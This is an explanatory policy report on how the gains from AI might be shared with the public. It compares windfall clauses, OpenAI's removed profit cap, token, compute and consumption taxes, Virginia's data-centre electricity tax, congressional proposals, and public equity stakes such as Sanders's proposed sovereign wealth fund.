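Which arrangement is better for the public depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. For a simplified comparison, suppose that under the cap the nonprofit received nothing until investors reached their combined limit, and everything after that. Leaving the warrant aside, the nonprofit's 26% stake is worth more than the cap only if OpenAI pays out less than about 1.35 times that limit. If OpenAI paid out ten times the limit, the nonprofit would have received 90% under the cap but gets only 26% from its shares. The nonprofit therefore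 gained if payouts are modest, and gave up most if they are extreme, which is the situation windfall promises are designed for. The warrant makes up for some of this, but OpenAI has not said exactly how many shares it could bring.

The change also shows how a company can undo such a promise without breaking the law. The nonprofit that stood to receive the excess also controlled the business, and the board approved the new terms unanimously. OpenAI made several changes during nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but it still removed the cap. An independent distributor would be harder to persuade, but it might still accept a large sum now instead of an uncertain claim on a distant windfall.

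### Company promises and founders' pledges

No AI company is publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause. A company could sign in secret, but it would then gain no goodwill from customers or employees.

Companies have kept smaller promises. Before going public in 2004, Google said it would contribute about 1% of its equity and profits to its foundation, and O'Keefe and colleagues report that it followed through the next year. Google was about to become much richer when it made that promise, but the share was small and the payment came soon, so it had little time or reason to change its mind.

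Wealthy founders also promise to give away their own money. Billionaires who join the Giving Pledge, which Bill and Melinda Gates started with Warren Buffett, say they will donate more than half of their wealth, but the pledge is not legally binding. Members of Founders Pledge, a charity for technology entrepreneurs, sign a binding contract to donate a percentage of what they receive when they sell their shares.

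Founders' pledges to donate their own wealth can produce money much sooner than a Windfall Clause, because a founder can become very rich long before the company earns 0.1% of gross world product. They also cost the company nothing, so its other shareholders have no reason to object. But they affect only the founder's own stake. If a founder owns 2% of a company and gives away 80% of that stake, charities receive 1.6% of the company's value. The founder usually decides which causes to support and, under a pledge like Founders Pledge, when to sell the shares.

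## Taxing the profits and use of AI

A government can tax a company that hasn't promised to share its profits, and elected representatives, rather than the company's founders, then decide how to spend the money. But legislators have to choose what to tax, and companies can adjust to almost any tax.

### Tax base, incidence and economic rent

The tax base is what a government measures to work out how much tax someone owes, such as a company's profit, a household's spending or a building's electricity use. Even a high tax rate raises little money if the base is small or easy to hide.

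The incidence of a tax is how its cost is split between different people. Whoever pays the tax to the government may pass some of the cost on to others. If a government charges an AI company $10 on every $100 subscription and the company raises its price to $107, its customers bear $7 of the tax and its shareholders bear $3. Whoever can more easily go elsewhere usually bears less. If customers have a good open-weight alternative, for example, the company can't raise its price much without losing them.

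Economic rent is profit beyond what investors needed to make an investment worthwhile. If investors would have built a data centre for a profit of $8 million a year and it earns $20 million, the other $12 million is rent. A government could take half the rent and the data centre would still be worth building. If it took half of all profit, investors would cancel any project they expected to earn only the $8 million they needed.

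Rent is hard to measure. Suppose ten start-ups each spend $1 billion, nine fail, and the tenth earns $12 billion. The winner's profit looks like rent, but nobody would have backed any of the ten without the hope of such a profit. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn in *Public finance in the age of AI* that high profits may be a reward for this risk.

One proposed tax would in theory fall only on rent, the profit above the return investors need. A company deducts all its spending at once but cannot deduct interest. At a rate of 20%, a company that invests $100 immediately saves $20 in tax, so it puts in only $80 of its own money. If the investment pays back $110 a year later, the company owes $22 and keeps $88, the same 10% return it would have made without the tax. If the investment pays back $150 instead, the company owes $30. Assuming investors needed a 10% return, $40 of that $150 is rent,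 and the additional $8 in tax is a fifth of it. The method works only if the government also shares losses in full, which is difficult in practice.

### Six taxes compared

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options ranging from a fee on data centres' water use to a tax on layoffs. Most of the debate concerns six broader kinds of tax.

| Tax on | What the government measures | Who is likely to bear it | How people avoid it | What it discourages |
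|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate profit | Revenue minus permitted costs | Mainly shareholders, partly workers and customers | Moving profit to low-tax countries; claiming more deductions | Investment, unless companies can deduct its full cost |
| Excess profit | Profit above a normal return or a past average | Shareholders, if the profit really is rent | The same methods; overstating the capital invested | Risky projects, if the government ignores losses |
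| Capital gains | The rise in an asset's value, usually when the owner sells | Shareholders | Keeping the shares and borrowing against them | Selling shares |
| Consumption | What people spend | Consumers, including those living on existing wealth | Hiding sales; doing more at home | Buying taxed goods instead of untaxed ones |
| Computing power | Chips, computing time or electricity | Data-centre owners, then their customers | Building elsewhere; using more efficient chips and software | Building data centres and training models |
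| Tokens | The number or price of tokens processed | Mostly users | Running a model privately; hiding AI inside other products | Using AI |

A capital gains tax can cover gains that a profit tax misses, because founders and early investors can become rich while their company is still losing money. But in the United States they don't owe this tax until they sell, and if they die before selling, their heirs never pay tax on gains from before the death.

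The best way to tax AI depends on the tax's purpose. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) suggest three purposes: making companies pay for harm they cause, sharing gains and costs more fairly, and funding regulators, which would help them hire the experts they lack.

These aims can conflict. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* points out that a tax that sharply reduces the use of AI also shrinks its own base, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI. If the tax is on the computing power used for training, its base also shrinks as training becomes more efficient. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, considers such a tax about as bad as a tax can be by the usual economic standards, though sensible for someone who simply wants less AI.

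### When income moves from labour to capital

About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, such as income and payroll taxes. Korinek and Lockwood ask what governments should do if AI takes over most work and that base shrinks. They use a simple model of the economy in which *α* is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and *ε* measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their take-home pay. The most a government can collect by taxing wages, as a share of the economy's output, is:

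(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

The numerator is labour's share of income, and the denominator allows for people working less as the tax rises. The results below use *ε* = 0.5 as an example.

| Capital's share of income | Tax rate on wages that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (roughly today's share) | 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 91% | 18% |
| 95% | 98% | 5% |

These are upper limits, not recommended rates. Revenue could still grow in dollars if AI made the economy much larger, but it would shrink as a share of economic output.

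While people are still the main consumers, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mostly on taxing consumption. A 25% tax on spending has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth, since either way $100 buys a fifth less. The tax therefore reaches people who live off their shares. It doesn't penalise saving, because the money buys a fifth less whether its owner spends it now or in ten years. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a flat consumption tax would have to be about 37.5% to replace all current US taxes.

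Poorer people spend more of their income, so a consumption tax alone would take a larger share of it. Korinek and Lockwood would avoid this by returning the money in equal payments. If one person spends $20,000 and another $200,000, a 25% tax collects $5,000 and $50,000. An equal split gives each $27,500, which leaves the first person $22,500 better off.

Korinek and Lockwood would apply a token tax only to people's personal use of AI at this stage. If a bakery paid tax on the AI that plans its deliveries, the tax would raise the price of its bread, and the bakery might choose a worse planning method to avoid it. They would mostly leave taxes on computing power and robots for a later stage, because these taxes discourage useful investment.

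In that later stage, AI systems would own most of the capital and use much of what they produced for their own purposes, so a tax on human spending would no longer reach that output. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing these systems to harvesting a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on the systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. With very fast growth and different assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, it is about 11%. Both figures assume that a government can still collect the tax from such systems, which may be harder than choosing the right rate.

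Korinek and Lockwood (2026) disclose in *The future of tax policy* that Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic. Their framework would spare AI companies' investments from new taxes for now, but this conclusion follows from a standard result in economics that long predates Anthropic.

### Who gains when AI software becomes abundant

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, published in September, reach a different ranking because they ask which policies would reduce inequality. Their model rests on these assumptions:

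- Production needs both physical capital, such as computers and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can supply.
- AI improves faster than people do.
- The ownership of AI is more concentrated than the ownership of capital, which is more concentrated than the ability to work.
- Each input earns roughly what it contributes.
- The government divides the revenue from each tax equally among everyone.
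- People keep control of AI.

Evidence clearly supports the second half of the third assumption. The US Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person has everything), is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth.

If AI can eventually do every essential task, thinking becomes abundant, because anyone with a spare computer can run another copy of the software. Computers and robots are still scarce, so nearly all income goes to their owners. If some tasks still need people, human work becomes the scarce input instead and wages hold up. In both cases, AI software itself eventually earns almost none of the economy's income.

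A token tax therefore helps only at first. It might initially reduce inequality more than a tax on capital, because so few people own AI companies, but its base later shrinks. Taxes on capital, including computers and robots, also reduce inequality in the long run, as do taxes on consumption, energy and land, though less strongly. Growiec and colleagues also favour giving everyone a share of the capital, which is a form of public ownership.

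The economic model predicts the direction of effects but not their size, and it leaves out how far a capital tax would reduce investment. That reduction is Korinek and Lockwood's main reason for preferring consumption taxes, so the two papers disagree less than their rankings suggest. The prediction that profits will move from software to hardware also depends on competition. A company with the only good AI model could keep charging far more than the model costs to run. Open-weight models make that harder. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3, rival developers' shares fell while NVIDIA's barely moved, which fits the prediction.

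### The case for taxing tokens

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) want researchers to work on token taxes because governments could collect them through the bills customers already receive. The developer would add a percentage to what it charges for tokens, and the tax would go to the country where the customer uses the model. Like Korinek and Lockwood, they would exempt businesses.

To stop developers from under-reporting tokens, the company whose computers run the model would check the count from outside. If that failed, the government would assume an average count for that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the system itself. The plan is weaker when developers run models on their own computers. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to these developers, who would then be checking their own counts.

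The business exemption also removes much of the original reason for the tax. Irwin and colleagues worry that employers replace workers with AI partly because governments tax labour more heavily, but those employers are business customers, so they would pay nothing. A tax that covered employers would address this but would cause the distortions that Korinek and Lockwood want to avoid.

Other critics doubt that governments need a new tax at all. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin says he does not expect AI to displace workers faster than society can handle, and sees no reason why ordinary taxes on income and consumption would stop working. A percentage tax on tokens is in effect a sales tax on AI, and countries with a value-added tax already have one.

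A fixed charge per token is harder to defend because the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others. Each developer also divides text in its own way, and could reduce its tax by making each token longer. The Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* compares token taxes to the "bit tax", a 1990s proposal to charge for each unit of data sent over the internet. Under that tax, someone watching a film would have paid far more than someone moving a million dollars between banks.

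### One person's token tax

In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $2 per million tokens sent through the API and $10 per million received. Someone who used it for a personal project, sending 20 million tokens a month and receiving 6 million, would have paid $40 plus $60, or $100 a month.

The table applies two taxes to this bill and assumes that OpenAI passes them on in full. One is 10% of the price, the rate Irwin and colleagues use as an example. The other is 50 cents per million tokens, just above the limit that the investor Mark Cuban proposed in May, according to Digital Today.

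| What happens | Monthly bill before tax | Tax at 10% of the price | Tax at 50 cents per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person uses GPT-6.1 Sol as before | $100 | $10 | $13 |
| A new version needs half the tokens, at the same price per token | $50 | $5 | $6.50 |
| A new version needs half the tokens, at twice the price per token | $100 | $10 | $6.50 |
| The person switches to a small open-weight model at home | $0 | $0 | $0 |

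In the second and third rows, the person gets the same work done. A percentage tax rises and falls with what they spend, but a fixed charge collects half as much even when the developer earns as much as before. A fixed charge also adds proportionally more to the price of cheap models. A 50-cent tax would have nearly doubled DeepSeek R1's launch price of $0.55 per million tokens sent.

More efficient models won't necessarily reduce revenue, because people may use them more. If the person in the second row did three times as much work as a result, the bill would rise to $150 and the percentage tax to $15.

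The government collects nothing from someone who runs a model at home, apart from any ordinary tax on the computer and electricity. The token tax also makes switching from a paid service to a home model slightly more attractive, since it now saves $110 a month instead of $100. Cuban would exempt open-source models and private use to avoid holding back innovation. Supporters of open models may welcome this, but the tax would then raise the least money where open models had been most successful. A percentage tax also collects nothing from free chatbots, because they have no price.

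### What the oil windfall tax raised

The United States introduced the Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax in 1980, after oil prices had more than doubled in little over a year. Producers paid up to 70% of the difference between the price of a barrel and a base price set by law, so despite its name, the tax was based on prices rather than profits.

Forecasters expected the tax to raise $393 billion. A 2006 review by the Congressional Research Service estimated that it had raised about $80 billion by 1988. Companies could deduct the tax from their taxable profits, which reduced their ordinary corporate tax, so the government's net gain was only about $40 billion. The review estimated that the tax had reduced US oil production by between 1% and 8%.

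Revenue fell short mainly because oil prices dropped, though forecasters had expected them to rise. With little windfall left to tax, Congress repealed the law in 1988.

A windfall tax should raise little when there is no windfall, so the shortfall alone does not make it a bad tax. But it would be a bad way to fund something people need every year, such as support for workers who have lost their jobs. AI profits may be even harder to forecast than oil profits, because a rival can publish a nearly equal model within months. A tax on actual profit would at least avoid the oil tax's other defect, which a producer with high costs could owe without making much money.

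### Virginia's tax on data centres

The clearest example of a new tax on the AI industry is in Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world. Governor Abigail Spanberger signed the tax into law on 30 June 2026, according to Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026). The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 until July 2028. Operators also owe the tax on power they generate themselves, so they cannot avoid it by building their own gas plants.

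The state can keep at most $600 million a year and must refund the rest to operators in proportion to what they paid. Data centres would reach that limit by using about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours. If they used 20% more, the refunds would reduce the effective rate to about 0.9 cents.

The first payment was $25 million, according to Kutner (2026), *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million*. Another $66.5 million came in October. Schmidt (2026), in *Virginia runs $394 million ahead of revenue forecast through October*, gives a total of $91.4 million for the first four months of the financial year. Virginia needs about $64 million a month to reach the forecast $600 million by the end of June, which looks realistic if October was typical. Electricity use is much easier to predict than an oil price, and utilities already measure it.

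In the same budget, Virginia's legislators kept data centres' exemption from sales tax on equipment until 2035. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) estimates that the exemption costs the state about three times as much as the new tax can raise. That would put the exemption's cost at around $1.8 billion a year.

The tax also gives Virginia a reason to want more data centres, a point Yancey (2026) makes in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates* about using the money to reduce insurance costs for 200,000 residents. The cap limits this incentive because the state gains nothing from growth beyond $600 million. Still, legislators will find it harder to restrict data centres once people's health insurance depends on the tax revenue.

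### Proposals in Congress

Several members of Congress have proposed federal taxes on AI. The most detailed plan for a token tax is a House bill that Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced in August 2026. As Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever was higher. These rates would rise with unemployment once it passed 5%. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as housing construction and child care.

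For a company that charges the market price for every token, the 3% calculation would normally produce the larger amount. The 2% calculation would matter only if the tokens were worth more than one and a half times the revenue, for instance because the company sold them far below the market price to gain customers.

The bill would also tax companies that run open-weight models to reduce their workforce costs, according to Rep. Casar's office. This addresses part of the problem in the token-tax example, but officials would have to prove why a company employed fewer people.

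Other proposals use different tax bases. Representative Andrea Salinas would charge data centres nationwide 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, which is projected to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Thomson Reuters. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed a new excise tax and less generous tax treatment for AI data centres. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to tax data centres based partly on their energy use. Senator Bernie Sanders would make three AI companies pay a tax in shares, creating a public shareholding.

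Some business leaders support taxing AI. Faivre and Cen note that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has emphasised taxation as a way to share the gains if AI displaces workers. In May 2025 Amodei suggested to Axios that perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model could go to the government. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that a tax could be general or target AI companies in particular. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said the company was willing to pay a 10% token tax. But when Fortune asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they supported the taxes proposed in Congress, neither replied.

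Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a vote. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax bill can pass with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. Republicans used it to cut taxes in 2017, and Democrats used it in 2022 to set a minimum tax on large companies. Senate rules largely restrict the procedure to revenue and spending, so Democrats probably could not use it to require safety audits.

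President Trump could veto a tax passed this way, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him. He has shown more interest in the federal government owning shares in AI companies, and planned to discuss the idea with them, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*. A federal AI tax is therefore more likely to pass Congress in 2027 than it was in 2026, but it probably can't become law without a compromise with Trump.

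### Low profits today

A profit tax raises nothing from an unprofitable company. Ramzanali reported in October 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were unprofitable and so paid no federal corporate income tax. They may also pay less than expected in their first profitable years, because US companies can use past losses to offset most of their later profit.

The companies that earn large profits from AI mostly sell chips, computing power or advertising. Ramzanali cites estimates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Microsoft's effective federal tax rate was 2.4% and Amazon's was 1.4%, compared with the standard rate of 21%.

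Much of this comes from rules that let companies deduct the cost of a data centre immediately instead of over several years. The Tax Foundation, which generally favours lower taxes on investment, says immediate deduction is not a special tax break, because companies deduct the money in the year they spend it. Korinek and Lockwood's ideal tax on rent also allows immediate deduction, but it does not let companies deduct interest. When a company borrows to invest and deducts both the cost and the interest, the government can end up subsidising the investment. Ending one of the two deductions would therefore be better justified than ending both.

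Low profits are also a reason to legislate early. A tax on profits above a very high threshold would cost AI companies nothing this year, so, as with a Windfall Clause, they might resist it less now than after a windfall.

### Moving profits elsewhere

A profitable company can lower its taxes by reporting its profits in another country. For example, an American developer could transfer the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, then pay the subsidiary a large fee for every use of the model. The fee reduces the developer's profit in the United States and adds to the subsidiary's profit, which is taxed at a lower rate.

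Tax authorities can reject a fee that unrelated companies would not have agreed to, but they need a comparable sale to judge it by. The best AI models are much easier to move than a car factory, and they are much harder to value because developers rarely sell the rights to them.

Taxes on sales or electricity avoid this problem because customers and data centres are in known locations. But a company can build its next data centre in another state, and a tax on sales applies even to a company that is losing money.

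### Lobbying

Companies can also influence the law before it takes effect. Virginia's Senate voted to end the sales-tax exemption early, but the final budget kept it and added a smaller, temporary tax with a cap. TaxProf Blog describes this compromise as essentially what the industry's lobbyists had asked for.

Until then, the industry had protected its tax breaks by threatening to move elsewhere, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*. The threat became less convincing once other states began considering their own restrictions. Virginia's Senate Democrats saw this and pressed for more money. A state gets a better deal when its neighbours are also willing to say no to the industry, which is an argument for a national tax. But that would also give the whole industry a single law to lobby against.

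### Deciding what counts as AI

Legislators also have to define which activities they are taxing. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity used to produce search results counts as AI-related, since people's searches indirectly create data for training models. Companies would have an incentive to choose whichever definition reduced their tax.

The same problem affects revenue. Suppose a company sells office software for $15 a month, adds an AI assistant and raises the price to $20. The AI revenue might be $5, or much more if customers would otherwise have left, but the company could claim that the assistant was worth $1.

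Virginia avoided the problem by taxing nearly all data centres, whatever their computers do, so operators can't argue about which programs are AI. But a data centre that stores hospital records pays the same rate as one that trains a language model. A general tax on corporate profit needs no definition of AI either. The Tax Foundation argues that existing taxes on profits, capital gains and property will probably capture any unusually high returns from AI. If so, legislators could raise more from AI by closing gaps in those taxes than by creating a new one, though they would have to wait until the developers were profitable.

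## Public shareholdings in AI companies

A government that takes shares instead of money doesn't have to wait for AI companies to become profitable. OpenAI was still losing money in March 2026, but investors valued it at $852 billion, so 5% of its shares would have been worth $42.6 billion. A government could put the shares in a public wealth fund, which is state-owned and uses its returns for the public.

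### Why take shares instead of money

Shares give their owner part of all future profits. Suppose a company earns $100 and pays the standard US corporate tax of 21%. The remaining $79 belongs to its shareholders, so a government with 5% of the shares has a claim to $3.95. To collect the same extra amount in tax, it would have to raise the rate to about 25%. A government with half the shares has a claim to $39.50, which together with the existing tax is equivalent to a tax rate of 60.5%.

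Moving profits to a low-tax country doesn't help a company avoid sharing them with a public shareholder, because shares in the parent company reflect the profits of the whole group.

Shares can also carry voting rights. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who usually votes with the Democrats, cares about these as much as the money. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he calls stock "far more valuable" than profits.

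A government can't pay for health care with shares. It has to sell them or wait for the company to pay a dividend, and the share price may fall in the meantime.

### Gifts of shares and equity taxes

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026. According to Quartz (2026), the fund would invest in AI companies and distribute the gains to citizens, including those with no investments of their own.

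Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later discussed a more specific plan with US officials. *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, a Tom's Hardware article citing the Financial Times, reports that under the plan every leading US AI developer would give 5% of its shares to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part.

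An equity tax would not need companies' agreement, because the law would require them to hand over shares. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026), law professors Polcz and Bearer-Friend argue that a tax is the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI. Legislators would set the size of the public's stake, whereas companies donating shares can choose an amount that suits them. People in the industry have discussed stakes of 1% to 5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

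### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced a bill for a much larger equity tax on 18 June 2026. A summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes a one-time tax of 50% of a company's equity, payable in stock. It would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Companies would have to pay within 90 days of the bill becoming law or, if they reached the threshold later, within 90 days of reaching it.

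A commission of seven would manage the fund. The president would nominate its members from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. It would have a chair, a vice-chair and one member each for labour, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety. No more than four members could belong to the same party.

The government could spend 5% of the shares' average market value each year, but the fund could not sell any shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The money would go towards direct payments to Americans and needs such as housing, education and health care. The bill would forbid using the fund to bail out AI companies.

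Several provisions are meant to prevent tax avoidance. Anyone who bought more than $25 million of AI products or services would have to tell the tax authorities, who could then check whether the seller owed the tax. A company that moved its headquarters abroad would still owe the tax if the same people still owned most of it or still ran it from the United States.

The threshold could discourage companies from growing. A start-up worth $4 billion with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing, but its owners would lose shares worth $2 billion if its sales rose by $1 million. They might turn customers away or sell the company to avoid this loss. Investors would also expect to lose half of any successful start-up, so they would fund fewer of them. The tax would have less effect on investments that companies had already made. A gradual scale, like the brackets in a Windfall Clause, would remove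 the sudden loss but make the tax more complicated.

The public's stake could also shrink if a company issued new shares. If it issued one new share for every ten in existence, a fund that owned 50% of the company and bought none of them would end up with about 45%. AI companies often issue shares to raise money and pay staff, so the law would need to give the fund additional shares to keep its stake at half.

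### Testing the $1,000 dividend

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that the fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is correct if the shares are worth $7 trillion. Paying $1,000 each to about 340 million people costs $340 billion, which is 5% of $6.8 trillion.

The table applies the same 5% to several possible stakes. It uses OpenAI's valuation from March 2026 and Anthropic's value after its first day on the stock market in November, which the Associated Press put at about $1.75 trillion.

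| Public stake | Value of the shares | 5% of that value | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |
| 5% of Anthropic | $87.5 billion | $4.4 billion | $13 |
| 50% of Anthropic | $875 billion | $43.8 billion | $129 |
| 50% of both companies | $1.3 trillion | $65 billion | $191 |
| The whole fund, as Sanders's office estimates it | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |

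A 50% stake in each of the two best-known AI developers would therefore fund less than a fifth of the promised dividend. Most of the $7 trillion would have to come from chipmakers, data-centre owners and the AI businesses of companies such as Google and Microsoft.

Paying each person $1,000 would also use nearly all the money the bill allows the government to spend. If half of that money went to housing, education and health care, each person would receive about $500.

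Changes in share prices also make the size of the payments uncertain. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion shortly before Sanders introduced the bill, and half the company would then have supported a payment of $71 a person. By November it would have supported $129. Prices could fall just as quickly, and the tax might lower them if investors expected the commission to block profitable products. Using an average value would smooth the payments but not protect them from a long decline.

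The government would not have spent any money on the shares, but the public would own half of each company and so would bear half of the loss if its value fell, including through lower payments. Sanders's office, however, says that the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government.

### Companies that pay no dividends

Even if the shares kept their value, the fund might not have the cash. Sanders said the money would come from dividends, but acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, expects no normal dividends from AI companies "for a very long time" (Mueller, 2026, *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*).

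The companies would also have to pay out twice as much as the fund needed, because private shareholders would own the other half and receive the same dividend per share. To supply the fund with $350 billion, they would have to pay $700 billion in dividends, more than two and a half times what NVIDIA would earn in a year at the rate of its latest quarter. If the companies instead paid dividends worth 1% of their value, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $206 a person.

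The commission could use its votes to press for larger dividends, but a company that pays out more has less to spend on research and computing power. Many US companies also return money to shareholders by buying back shares. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so a buyback would give it a larger percentage of the company but no cash.

Congress could solve the cash problem by letting the fund sell some shares. If the fund sold 5% of its holding every year, after ten years it would have about 60% of its original shares and own about 30% of each company instead of 50%, assuming the companies issued no new shares. This might still be good for the public if the remaining shares rose in value, but the commission would have fewer shareholder votes. Sanders's ban on sales would prevent that loss of control but leave less cash for the yearly payments he promises.

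### Norway's and Alaska's funds

Supporters of an AI fund often cite Norway and Alaska, which both invest oil wealth for the public. Norway's fund has more than $2 trillion, or over $390,000 per citizen (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). Alaska's has over $89 billion, or about $120,000 per resident, and paid a $1,000 dividend in 2025.

The $7 trillion in Sanders's estimate is about $20,600 a person. That is about a sixth of what Alaska's fund holds per person, but his fund would pay the same dividend. Alaska also limits yearly withdrawals to about 5% of its fund's average value, but uses most of that money for public services. Norway's government aims to spend about 3% of its fund a year, and uses the money to support the ordinary budget instead of sending citizens cheques.

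Both funds can sell what they own, and they spread their money over many investments. Norway's owns shares in thousands of companies, which makes the country less dependent on oil. An AI fund that couldn't sell its shares would depend on one industry. One advantage is that it would grow most if AI companies became extremely profitable, perhaps by replacing workers who then needed support. But if the companies did badly, the payments would shrink even if many people had already lost their jobs.

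Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out a more basic difference, which is that Norway and Alaska invested revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). Sanders replies that AI companies also rely on something that belongs to everyone, because they trained their models on humanity's books, music and conversations. This is a reasonable argument for sharing the gains, but it doesn't show that half is the right share, or that only Americans should receive it.

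### Separating AI from other businesses

Companies such as Google earn money from AI and from other businesses, but Sanders wants the public to own half of only the AI part. The bill would therefore make these companies split in two within 90 days. The AI company could not own shares in a business outside AI, lend it money, or share directors or senior managers with it, and no such business could own the AI company.

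Splitting a large company so quickly would be very difficult. Google uses AI in its search engine and Microsoft builds it into office software, so they would have to decide which half got the staff, patents, computers and cash. Managers who wanted to protect existing shareholders could put as much as possible in the untaxed part.

The split could also leave the new AI companies short of money. Google can pay for AI research with its advertising profits, but an independent AI company would have to find other investors, who would know that the public already owned half. Microsoft would apparently also have to give up its 27% of OpenAI, since much of its business is unrelated to AI.

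Officials can collect an equity tax of half a company's shares without knowing what the shares are worth, but they need a value to calculate 5% of the fund each year. This is easy for Anthropic because it has a daily share price. An unlisted company may have only the price that a few investors agreed months earlier, and a newly separated AI business may not have even that.

### What the votes could control

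Sanders wants the commission to use its votes to block decisions that hurt Americans, such as ones that could cause widespread job losses. With exactly half the votes, the commission could usually block a proposal that needed a majority shareholder vote, but it would need other shareholders' support to pass one.

However, shareholders rarely vote on whether to release a model or replace workers. They elect directors, who appoint the managers who make such decisions. The commission's influence would therefore depend on each company's rules for choosing directors. At OpenAI, the nonprofit foundation appoints the directors, so even half the shares might give the commission little control unless the law also changed that rule.

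The commission would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. These duties would often conflict. If an AI product would replace 50,000 call-centre workers but make the company much more profitable, the commissioners would have to choose between protecting jobs and increasing the public's dividend. Promoting fair competition would also conflict with the fund's financial interests, because it would own half of every large AI company and would lose money whenever those companies cut prices to compete with each other.

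A public shareholding gives the public a vote inside the company, which a tax or an impact statement does not. A commission with a safety expert could question managers about a dangerous model before its release, and try to replace directors who ignored the answers. But the president would choose the commissioners, and a president who wanted faster development could nominate people who agreed. Either party could worry about government stakes under the other's administration. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, has opposed them partly because of what they could mean under a Democratic administration, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026).

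### A regulator that profits from AI

A government that owns part of an AI company profits when the company grows, but it may have to stop the company from releasing a dangerous product. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that the government would have a vested interest in decisions about limiting an OpenAI model. DeHaven adds that the government cannot stay neutral if it owns a stake, because it buys from AI companies and can investigate, sue or subsidise them.

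This conflict could easily arise in practice. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was both discussing how the government might hold AI shares and leading its work on export controls for Anthropic's models. That month he reportedly warned Altman not to release GPT-5.6 without approval. There is no evidence that the talks about shares affected these decisions. But if the government had owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, Anthropic would have had good reason to suspect favouritism.

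A shareholding could also give the government a financial motive to restrict open-weight models. A free model that lets customers leave OpenAI saves them money but lowers the value of OpenAI's shares. Zuckerman warns that a fund may protect AI companies from regulation and competition, including competition from China.

Taxes create a milder version of the same conflict, since a government that taxes profits also gains when they rise. But a general profit tax doesn't favour one company over another. Altman's plan would reduce favouritism among the leading developers by taking the same percentage from each, but the government would still have an incentive to protect them all from smaller or foreign rivals.

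Direct payments to voters could make the conflict worse. If a safety law reduced the value of Sanders's fund by a fifth, it would eventually cost each person about $200 a year. Many people might consider that a fair price for safety, but the companies could campaign against the law by warning voters that their cheques would shrink.

The government might also feel obliged to rescue a failing company that it partly owned. The Decoder compares this danger to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments used public money to save banks they considered too big to fail. Sanders's ban on bailouts covers only the fund's money, so Congress could still pay for a rescue from other sources.

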